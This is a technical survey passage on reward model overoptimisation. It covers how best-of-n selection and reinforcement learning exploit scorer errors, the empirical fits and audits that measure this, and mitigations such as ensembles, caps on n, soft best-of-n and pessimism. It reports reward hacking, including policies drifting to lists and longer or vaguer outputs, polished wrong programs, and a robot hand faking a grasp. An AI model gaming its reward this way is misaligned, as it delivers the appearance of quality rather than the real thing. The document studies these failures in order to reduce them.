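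Later work supports the rise and fall more strongly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods like DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve.

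### What the two coefficients mean

In the best-of-n formula, $\alpha$ is the gain per unit of distance at the start. In the reinforcement learning formula, it is the gain at $d = 1$, where the logarithm is zero. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how quickly the gain per unit of distance falls with further optimisation.

Gao and colleagues connect $\alpha$ with random error in the scores. Suppose the score is the gold reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings an expected

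$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

points of gold reward. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in score is real and half is lucky error. Independent errors of this kind slow the rise in the gold score but can't make it fall, so the fall needs another explanation.

They attribute $\beta$ mainly to responses unlike any in the training data. If the longer answer was always better in the training pairs, a scorer may learn that longer is better without limit, and optimisation will then produce answers past the length where that holds. This is a plausible explanation of the curves, but the fits don't identify the cause.

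### Scorer size, training data and the policy

Larger scorers did better. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the scorer's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fit every size, and only $\beta$ fell as the scorers grew. A small fall in $\beta$ matters because the height and position of the peak gold score both depend on an exponential of $\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves it from a KL divergence of 7.4 to one of 20.

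More data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but the coefficients followed no clear pattern. Scorers of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the old ones. The loss on held-out pairs was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same comparisons, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different ones. A scorer that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693.

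Gao and colleagues suspected, on evidence they describe as weak, that two reward models with the same held-out loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. If so, a test on fixed pairs of answers would predict how well a reward model holds up under optimisation, at least among models trained in the same way on labels from the same source.

The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better responses than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. The gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the scorer's rating and the gold score was nearly the same for both, even though one might expect a more capable policy to exploit the scorer's errors sooner. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

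Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, which has the same effect as stopping early. The researchers warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation across methods. The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the scorer's own rating. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in that rating to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

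The fitted curve also gives an estimate of what fresh comparisons are worth. Suppose developers retrain the scorer $k$ times, each time covering a distance of $d/k$, and suppose that distances add up and the coefficients stay the same. The total gain is then

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d \log k$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, splitting the distance to the peak into two rounds would raise the gain from 1.36 to 2.30. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail when the number of rounds $k$ is large, because the formula is wrong at small distances. But it is consistent with Bai and colleagues' decision to collect new comparisons every week.

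### How the peak grows with the number of comparisons

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues revisited the effect of the amount of data, using much larger models. Their theorem limits the gain from $M$ comparisons to the order of $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the divergence budget is large enough. To test whether real scorers follow this pattern, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and trained scorers from Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

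The training data came from 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. For each prompt, a 4-billion-parameter policy generated 600 responses, which the researchers divided into 300 pairs. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons from two prompts, and the largest had 300,000 from all 1,000. The researchers tested each scorer on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, applied best-of-$n$ for values of $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any $n$.

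They repeated the experiment with noisy labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of the original labels. They also weighted the 8,192 responses by the exponential of their scores, which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. For each combination, they fitted a constant plus a multiple of some function of $M$ to the peaks of ten scorers. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation each fit explains, for four of the combinations.

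| Scorer size | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Clean | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Clean | Weighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The peak clearly grows much more slowly than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but it is much harder to tell whether it follows $\sqrt{\log M}$ or $\log M$. For the smallest scorer, the two fit almost equally well with clean labels, and $\log M$ fits slightly better with noisy ones. Neither difference is statistically significant. For the two larger scorers with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits significantly better.

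The two functions are hard to separate because they have almost the same shape over this range. If both curves pass through the same values at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ between those points by at most about 4% of the total rise. Even at 30 million comparisons, the rise from 600 would be only 1.59 times the rise from 600 to 300,000 under $\sqrt{\log M}$, and 1.74 times under $\log M$. Both formulas predict diminishing returns, which matter more than the choice of formula to a developer deciding how many comparisons to buy.

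The fits are also a limited test of the theorem. The theorem assumes rewards are independent, so it predicts no gain from choosing among responses that nobody has compared. Every test response in the experiment was new, yet the scorers still did better than random choice. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the match in shape.

The researchers enlarged the training set by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the benefit of more comparisons can't be separated from the benefit of more varied prompts. If a scorer's gold score was still rising at $n = 8{,}192$, its true peak would be higher than the recorded one. The fits also don't test the theory's implication that the divergence budget should grow with $\log M$, because they concern the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs.

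Both methods choose among responses generated by the reference policy, and Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. The results therefore don't cover the unfamiliar responses that a policy can learn to generate during reinforcement learning.

### Ensembles

More data and larger scorers are expensive. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several scorers on the same comparisons and combined their scores. If the scorers make different mistakes, a response that one of them overrates will get ordinary scores from the others.

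They compared three rules. The first takes the mean score and the second takes the lowest. The third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, so it penalises disagreement. The table applies these rules to invented scores from five scorers for two answers to the egg question, the correct B and the incorrect D.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
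| B | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| D, if one scorer overrates it | 3.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| D, if all five overrate it | 1.9, 1.8, 2.0, 1.9, 1.7 | 1.86 | 1.7 | 1.85 |

When one scorer makes a large mistake, the mean still ranks D first, but the two cautious rules rank B first. When all five scorers make the same mistake, every rule ranks D first.

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion, and scorers with 7 million to 1.3 billion. The five scorers in each ensemble had the same starting model and training data, and differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. To imitate disagreement between people, the researchers also ran the experiments with 25% of the labels reversed.

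With scorers of 44 million parameters and best-of-n up to $n = 12{,}500$, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single scorer by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy labels. These percentages depend on where the researchers set the gold score's zero, so the shape of the curves is more informative. The gold score never started to fall under the two cautious rules, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy.

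In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but the gold score still fell unless the researchers added a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and didn't noticeably reduce performance, whereas a single scorer needed a weight of 0.2, which also limited improvement. The scorers' disagreement about the policy's responses helps to explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only by about 20% when the reward included a penalty for disagreement.

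Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, asked how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and trained five scorers from each copy for every task. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs with ensembles whose members came from the same run. The preference data came from people.

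The scorers were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. The 25 largest ones for summarising Reddit posts had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two scorers with separate pretraining chose different winners from the same 16 responses more than half of the time. Scorers with separate pretraining also gave the winner a markedly lower score than the scorer that chose it, which suggests that the disagreements weren't just ties between equally good responses. The drop was smaller for scorers that shared its pretraining. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreements.

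Their main judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences. In best-of-n on the Reddit posts, it scored the selected summary above one from the reference policy 85.3% of the time when a single scorer made the selection, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90% when an ensemble of separately pretrained scorers did. In reinforcement learning, the judge's ratings often fell when a single scorer supplied the reward, and they fell least often when an ensemble of separately pretrained scorers did.

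Some errors appeared in every member. The researchers found several ways in which the trained policies had moved far from both the reference policy and the preference data:

- The assistant put about half of its answers in the form of lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that form, whether preferred or rejected.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original.
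- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

Ensembles did not prevent any of these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's members disagree about borderline cases similar to their training pairs, but far from those pairs they can all extend the same pattern in the same wrong way. Penalising disagreement does not discourage these shared errors.

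This is a concern for attempts to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three output layers on one shared network, so scoring a response takes little more computation than with one layer. In tests with a scorer of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, the gold score rose and then fell under ordinary PPO, and the shared design countered the fall. *UMM-RM* (2025), which merges several expert networks into one reward model, lists other designs that save computation, including averaging the weights of scorers trained under different conditions. It cites a comparison in which members with their own small sets of trainable weights resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in the output layer. That fits the finding that diversity matters, but members built on one pretrained network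 still share any errors that come from it.

### Errors that a gold model misses

A gold reward model is itself a learned scorer. It shows how optimisation exploits the difference between a scorer and the gold model, but not the difference between the gold model and people. Gao and colleagues published a sample in which the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned the right answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-30,000 returned a wrong answer, an explanation of potholes, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55.

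People's judgements can also differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such feedback, and a scorer trained on the gold model's labels, would both give this trick high scores. The true reward can therefore start to fall while the gold score is still rising.

The gold model's own error could also account for part of a measured decline, because the strange responses that strong optimisation produces may be as unlike its training data as they are unlike the scorer's. However, the human judgements that Stiennon and colleagues collected show that the rise and fall also occurs when people are the judges.

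Simulated label noise doesn't reproduce human error either. Coste and colleagues reversed a random quarter of the labels, so the mistakes favoured no particular kind of response and would tend to average out with enough data. But if human labellers favour long or confident answers, the scorer and every member of an ensemble would learn that bias more reliably from more comparisons.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge can matter by rating the same policies a second time with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the preference data. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles above single scorers. But in reinforcement learning, its ratings showed more cases in which further optimisation made the responses worse, some of which the first judge, trained on the same preferences as the scorers, did not detect.

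## Audits of fixed candidate pools with checkable answers

A gold reward model can share the errors of the scorer under test. Some tasks, such as arithmetic and writing code with tests, avoid this problem because a program can mark the answers. To audit a reward model on these tasks, researchers sample a large pool of responses to each prompt, mark each response right or wrong, and have the reward model score them all. They can then calculate the accuracy of best-of-n for every $n$ up to the pool's size without sampling again.

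### Every n from one pool

Suppose a pool holds $K$ responses to a prompt, ranked from the lowest score (1) to the highest ($K$). Best-of-n returns the response at rank $j$ if a random draw of $n$ responses includes it and takes the other $n-1$ from the $j-1$ responses below it. Let $m_j$ be 1 if the response at rank $j$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected accuracy is then

$$\frac{1}{\binom{K}{n}} \sum_{j=n}^{K} m_j \binom{j-1}{n-1}$$

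which testers average over prompts. Responses with tied scores share their average mark.

The estimate gets noisier as $n$ grows. With 500 prompts and 32 responses to each, the figure for $n=1$ averages all 16,000 marks, while the figure for $n=32$ uses only the 500 marks given to the top-ranked responses and can have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The highest point of a noisy curve also tends to be too high, which exaggerates any later fall. Gui and colleagues therefore count a decline only if a 95% interval that allows for the choice of peak excludes zero.

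### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

Gui and colleagues applied this method to the public pools that Frick and colleagues built, with 32 responses to each of about 500 prompts per task. The language models Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini wrote the responses. The tasks are competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), multiple-choice questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+) and instructions with checkable rules (IFEval). Thirteen reward models on five tasks make 65 combinations.

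For each combination, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses with the average over all 32. The top four were less accurate than average in six combinations. All six were on MBPP+, the code task among the five, where nearly half of the reward models failed this test.

| Reward model, on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Top four minus average | Best $n$ | Accuracy lost between best $n$ and $n=32$ |
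|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-reward | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-RM-7B-alpha | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

Eurus-RM-7B is the only one of the 13 with a statistically supported rise and fall. Its accuracy peaked at $n=2$ and was 0.059 lower at $n=32$ (interval 0.018 to 0.100). Starling-RM-7B-alpha, InternLM2 7B and Nemotron were harmful at every $n$ above 1. The estimates for the other two models have the same signs but could be noise.

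All six models ranked the programs little better than chance or worse, so these failures reflect rankings that were poor throughout, not rankings that were right on average and wrong at the top. The result also depends somewhat on how many responses count as the top. Using two instead of four turns one GPQA combination negative as well, and using eight moves Eurus-RM-7B just above zero.

The averages combine very different results for different policies, the language models that wrote the programs. Eurus-RM-7B's top four programs were 0.130 more accurate than average for Llama 3 8B and 0.127 less accurate for Claude 3 Haiku. The loss by $n=32$ was 0.011 for Llama and 0.178 for Claude. The other five reward models in the table also did well on some policies and badly on others, so a value of $n$ that is safe with one policy may be harmful with another.

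The wrong programs that scored highly were more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function, to document it and to come with an explanation. Gui and colleagues don't claim that these features caused the high scores, because they didn't alter the programs to see how the scores changed.

The pools leave out prompts that the policy always or never answered correctly, so the losses would be smaller over a task's full set of prompts. The 13 reward models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may judge code better.

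### Changing what the reward model reads

In a second study, Gui and colleagues used larger pools and newer reward models. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generate 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 and the 1,319 school-level word problems in the GSM8K test set. They then scored the answers with three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 project.

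When the reward models read both the question and the answer, none of the eight curves had a supported decline up to $n=256$, and the largest estimated loss was 0.7 percentage points. On GSM8K, however, all four curves had peaked by $n=24$.

The researchers then showed the reward models only the answers. For the Tulu model on MATH-500, accuracy peaked at $n=4$ instead of $n=64$, then fell by 6.0 points by $n=256$. Removing the question had also changed the format. Reward models normally read the question as the user's message and the answer as the assistant's reply, but in this test the answer replaced the user's message. Either the missing question or the changed format could explain the result.

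To separate these explanations, the researchers restored the usual format. In one control they replaced the question with the words "[Question omitted]", and in another they paired each answer with the wrong question. The table gives the results for the two reward models they tested this way.

| Reward model | Input | Rank accuracy | Top 1% minus average | Best $n$ | Loss by $n=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
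| Tulu 3 8B | Question and answer | 0.741 | +0.054 | 64 | 0.005 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Answer only | 0.581 | −0.031 | 4 | 0.060 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Question masked | 0.698 | +0.049 | 96 | 0.008 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Wrong question | 0.613 | +0.023 | 16 | 0.010 |
| Skywork 4B | Question and answer | 0.812 | +0.084 | 256 | none |
| Skywork 4B | Answer only | 0.799 | +0.101 | 256 | none |
| Skywork 4B | Question masked | 0.792 | +0.089 | 256 | none |
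| Skywork 4B | Wrong question | 0.639 | +0.005 | 8 | 0.023 |

Only the loss of 0.060 is statistically distinguishable from zero. Masking the question also left the Tulu model with no information about the problem, yet it ranked the answers almost as well as with the question. The missing question alone therefore can't explain the failure, and the change of format is a likelier cause. Sending text to a reward model in the wrong format could cause overoptimisation that the same model wouldn't otherwise show.

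Some of the 6-point loss may also come from the marking program, which looked for a final answer in a box. In the failing condition, the top-scoring 1% of answers were 2.6 points less likely than the rest to contain a box, so the program could have marked some of them wrong even if the mathematics was right.

### Choosing a cap on n

The simplest remedy is a limit on $n$. Gui and colleagues tested whether an audit on some prompts can set a useful limit for others. For each of the 65 combinations, they split the prompts in half. If the top four responses in one half were worse than average, they capped $n$ at the value with the highest accuracy in that half. Otherwise they left $n$ at 32. They then measured accuracy in the other half and repeated the test with the halves swapped.

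Over all 65 combinations, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.0085 compared with best-of-32. The six combinations in the table gained an average of 0.092, which accounts for nearly all of the overall gain. For the four reward models that peaked at $n=1$, the best cap means not using the reward model on code at all.

The researchers also asked which measurement best predicts where a cap will help. They calculated the best cap for each of the 130 halves, whether or not the top four had triggered one. In nine cases, that cap gave a supported gain in the other half, eight times on MBPP+ and once on GPQA. The table gives the AUC of three predictors, which is the chance that a predictor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the cap helped than to one where it didn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

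| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top four minus the average | 0.983 | 0.954–0.998 |
| Rank accuracy over the whole pool | 0.972 | 0.927–0.995 |
| Spread of the highest scores, without any marks | 0.355 | 0.133–0.589 |

Tail calibration predicted these cases extremely well, but ordinary rank accuracy did nearly as well, and the difference could easily be chance. An arbitrary choice in the method has at least as large an effect, since using the top two responses instead of the top four lowers the AUC to 0.972.

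In these pools, the reward models that failed at the top also ranked candidates poorly overall, so a developer could have found them with an ordinary accuracy test on code. This tempers the theoretical concern that a scorer can rank most pairs correctly and still fail at the top. Measuring performance at the top directly still helps to choose $n$, because rank accuracy does not predict where a curve will turn.

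### What a finite pool cannot certify

A curve that rises up to the pool size may fall beyond it. Gui and colleagues prove that, for any pool size, there is another scorer whose curve is almost exactly the same up to that size but then declines until selection is no better than random choice. A larger pool extends the range tested but can't rule out a fall beyond it.

Pools can miss rare errors, just as benchmarks can. An MBPP+ pool has 507 × 32 = 16,224 responses, so if a policy makes a certain kind of error once in 100,000 attempts, the pool has an 85% chance of containing no example of it.

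An audit's results are also specific to the policy, kind of prompt and input format tested, since changing any of these changed the results above. They don't cover the policy after training has altered it, because it can then write responses that the original almost never would. A program that checks only final answers can also mark a solution correct when its reasoning is wrong.

### Soft best-of-n and HedgeTune

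A cap limits how many responses the scorer can choose from. Soft best-of-n instead limits how strongly the choice favours the highest score, through $\lambda$ in its weights $e^{\lambda r}$. In the egg example, best-of-4 never returns a good answer. Soft best-of-4 returns one 52% of the time at $\lambda=1$ and 54% at $\lambda=0.5$, compared with 50% for a random choice. It avoids most of the harm of best-of-4 but improves little on a random choice, because the scores contain little useful information about these answers.

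Khalaf and colleagues show that the expected true reward stops rising at the best $\lambda$, where the score and the true reward are uncorrelated among the responses, each weighted by its current probability of selection. Finding that $\lambda$ requires knowing the true reward. In the pools of 32, Gui and colleagues replaced each score with its rank so that the scale didn't matter, then chose $\lambda$ on one half of the prompts and tested it on the other. Average accuracy rose by 0.0068 compared with best-of-32, and by 0.092 on the six failing combinations, about the same as with the caps.

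HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, sets $n$ or $\lambda$ from a sample of responses that have both a score and a true reward:

1. Replace each score with its quantile $u$.
2. For a trial value of $n$ or $\lambda$, estimate the slope of the expected true reward.
3. Adjust the value until the slope is zero.

For best-of-n, with $R(u)$ as the true reward at quantile $u$, the slope is zero when

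$$\int_0^1 R(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

For the constructed scorer that is perfect up to the 0.99 quantile and worthless above it, the solution is $n = 9.49$. This lies between 9 and 10, which tie for the highest true reward.

The method assumes that the true reward has at most one peak. If there are several peaks, the slope may also be zero at a lower peak or at the bottom of a dip. A developer with a marked pool can avoid this risk for best-of-n by calculating the whole curve and choosing its highest point. Khalaf and colleagues note that an ordinary search over settings can find a good value.

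The first test of soft best-of-n used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with a true reward constructed to equal the score except among the top-scoring responses, where it fell as the score rose. When this mismatch affected the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best $\lambda$ had about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from $n \approx 50$ onwards. The second test used small scorers trained on labels from a gold reward model, with a quarter of the labels reversed in some runs, and applied them to 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward rose and then fell under best-of-n, soft best-of-n with a tuned $\lambda$ stayed at the peak. Where the scorer was misleading from the start, the best setting was $\lambda=0$, which picks a response at random.

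### Inference-time pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from a limit on the error in the selected scores. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square difference between score and true reward over the reference policy's responses. If a rule picks at random from the top-scoring share $q$ of responses, the average error of its picks is at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{q}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, picking from the top 10% raises the average score by 0.45 and allows an average error of up to 0.16. Picking from the top 1% raises the average score by 0.495 but allows an average error of up to 0.5, which could cancel the gain.

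The rule they propose, inference-time pessimism, replaces the KL divergence in the usual objective with the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is based on the squared ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the old ones and so penalises concentration on rare responses more heavily. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by

$$w(x,y) = \max\Big\{0,\ \frac{r(x,y) - t}{\beta}\Big\}$$

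where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and the threshold $t$ makes the weights average 1. The algorithm approximates this policy with samples:

1. Sample $n$ responses, score them, and find $t$.
2. Take responses one at a time and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Return the first accepted response, or one further sample if the rule accepts none.

For the egg answers with $\beta=1$, the threshold is 0.2 and the weights are 1.7 for D, 1.2 for B, 1.1 for C and 0 for A. The target policy returns a good answer 57.5% of the time, compared with 52% under the exponential weights of soft best-of-n at $\lambda = 1$.

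The linear weights matter more for rare responses. If scores run from 0 to 1 and $\beta=0.1$, no weight can exceed 11. A response that the reference policy writes once in 10,000 attempts then makes up at most about 0.1% of the target policy's responses. Under KL-penalised training with the same $\beta$, the weight could reach about 22,000. A rare response with an undeserved high score can therefore do little damage under pessimism, even when $n$ is very large.

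The guarantees depend on $\varepsilon$ and on coverage, $C$, which is larger when the reference policy rarely produces the responses that a good policy would. If a quarter of the reference policy's answers are right, $C=4$ for a policy that returns only right ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall in true reward is at most about $C/n + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ for best-of-n and $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ for pessimism with the best $\beta$. With $C=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the best-of-n bound falls to 0.14 at $n=86$ and grows after that. The bound for pessimism is 0.02, and more samples don't worsen it. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the order of pessimism's bound in the worst case.

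The rule needs scores on the same scale as the true reward, because $\varepsilon$ is defined by comparing the two directly. Bradley-Terry scores aren't on that scale. Adding a constant to them doesn't matter, since $t$ shifts with it, but stretching or shrinking the gaps between scores acts like changing $\beta$. The best $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which a developer can't know without some marked answers.

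Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with pessimism on three sets of questions with four reward models, using 8,192 samples per prompt from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. Pessimism had the higher average accuracy in eight of the 12 combinations, but the error ranges were separate in only one of them, where the weakest reward model, OASST, ranked answers to GSM8K. In that combination, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%.

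The comparison favours pessimism because the researchers used its best $\beta$ but kept best-of-n at $n=8{,}192$ rather than its best $n$. The results are evidence that pessimism protects against an excessive $n$, but not that it beats best-of-n with a well-chosen cap on $n$. Huang and colleagues suggest that right-or-wrong marking also narrows the gap between the two methods, since best-of-n has a better guarantee under their theory in that case.

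### Best-of-Tails

Exponential weights favour high scores strongly and linear weights favour them mildly. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between them separately for each prompt. They use the Tsallis divergences, a family with a setting $\alpha$ that includes the KL and $\chi^2$ divergences. If $z$ is the score divided by the penalty weight, the corresponding weights have the form

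$$\big[1 + (\alpha-1)z\big]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

which approaches $e^z$ as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and equals $1+z$ at $\alpha = 2$. For $z=5$, the weight is 148 in the exponential case, 12 at $\alpha=1.5$ and 6 at $\alpha=2$.

The method chooses the setting based on how closely the scores cluster near their maximum. It rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and assumes that the share within a distance $u$ of the maximum is about $u^{1/\kappa}$. Under this assumption, 10% of responses score within 0.01 of the maximum when $\kappa=2$, compared with one in 10,000 when $\kappa=0.5$. The method estimates $\kappa$ from the highest scores with the Hill estimator, a standard statistic for the tails of distributions.

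A large $\kappa$ moves the rule towards linear weights, because when many responses already score close to the maximum, favouring the very highest gains almost nothing and can still select an error. A small $\kappa$ moves it towards exponential weights, because milder weights would seldom select the few high-scoring responses. Hsu and colleagues call the large-$\kappa$ case "heavy-tailed", but here the term refers to scores crowded near a fixed maximum, not to the very large errors that cause catastrophic Goodhart.

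Hsu and colleagues report that Best-of-Tails gets better results than fixed rules in tests of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preference, with a range of policies and reward models. It needs no marked answers, but it assumes that the shape of the score distribution indicates where the scorer is unreliable. The AUC of 0.355 for the spread of the highest scores is a reason to doubt this assumption, although that measure is not the Hill estimate. Gui and colleagues didn't test Best-of-Tails, because their pools lacked suitably rescaled scores.

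### The caution penalty

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) lowers the score of any response that looks unfamiliar. The penalty reverses a technique from reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for visiting states it can't yet predict. Yu, Wu and Block freeze the reward model and train a smaller network to reproduce the internal representation from one of its layers on ordinary responses from the policy. The smaller network's squared error should be low for responses similar to these and high for unusual ones. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the score and returns the response with the highest result.

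Training the predictor requires prompts and sampled responses, but no marks. Coste and colleagues penalised disagreement within an ensemble for the same purpose. Their method requires several reward models, rather than one reward model and a predictor.

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 responses per prompt from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with OASST. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K but also tested it on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first at the best $n$ and then at $n=512$.

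| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K, but accuracy still fell by 1.5 points from its peak, although Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic. On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model worked best, so a developer would do better to replace it than to compensate for its errors with a penalty.

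Part of the gain probably comes from ranking badly formatted responses lower. In one example, the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was wrong and lacked the required marker before the final answer, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. An accuracy of 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard is lower than guessing would give on its many multiple-choice questions, which suggests that many selected responses contained no answer in the required form.

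Larger predictors reproduced the representations better but, unexpectedly, protected accuracy less, because they also did well on unusual responses. Replacing the reward model's representation with that of a random network removed most of the benefit. With the best weight for each, accuracy at $n=512$ on GSM8K was 81.0% with the reward model's representation and 74.9% with the random one.

The penalty assumes that the scorer makes its errors on unfamiliar responses. It would also count against an unusual but excellent answer, and it can't correct errors on ordinary-looking answers. The polished wrong programs in the MBPP+ pools might well have looked familiar to a predictor.

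These experiments also qualify the finding that failures occur only in code. OASST failed on school mathematics both in this study and in Huang and colleagues' study. Yu and colleagues report a decline on GSM8K for every reward model they plotted, including small Skywork-Reward-V2 models. Gui and colleagues found no supported decline when they tested models of this kind. The policies and the largest $n$ differed, so the task alone doesn't determine whether a reward model is safe to optimise against.

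### Marked answers or scores alone

The table lists what each rule needs and what has to be true for it to work.

| Rule | Marked answers | Other inputs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on $n$ | Needed | Order of the scores | New prompts and policy resemble those in the audit |
| Soft best-of-n | Needed to tune $\lambda$ | Scores or their ranks | One $\lambda$ suits all prompts |
| HedgeTune | Needed | Order of the scores | The true reward has at most one peak |
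| Inference-time pessimism | Not needed to run; useful to tune $\beta$ | Size of the scores | The average squared error is small |
| Best-of-Tails | Not needed | Size of the scores and their maximum | The distribution of scores indicates the risk |
| Caution penalty | Not needed to train; useful to tune its weight | Scores and the reward model's internal representations | Errors lie among unfamiliar responses |

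When no program can check the task, people or a stronger judge model can mark the answers, though the judge's errors carry over to the rule. Without any marks, a rule cannot distinguish a reliable scorer from an unreliable one that gives the same scores. Suppose the top-scoring 1% of programs all pass one set of tests and all fail another. The texts, scores and internal representations are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses no marks makes the same choices in both. It will either reject good programs in the first case or return bad ones in the second.

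## Reinforcement learning runs: score sizes against rank order

Best-of-n can only choose among responses sampled from the reference policy, whereas reinforcement learning samples each new batch from the updated policy. After several hundred updates, the policy can regularly produce text that it would almost never have produced at the start, with no close match in the reward model's training data.

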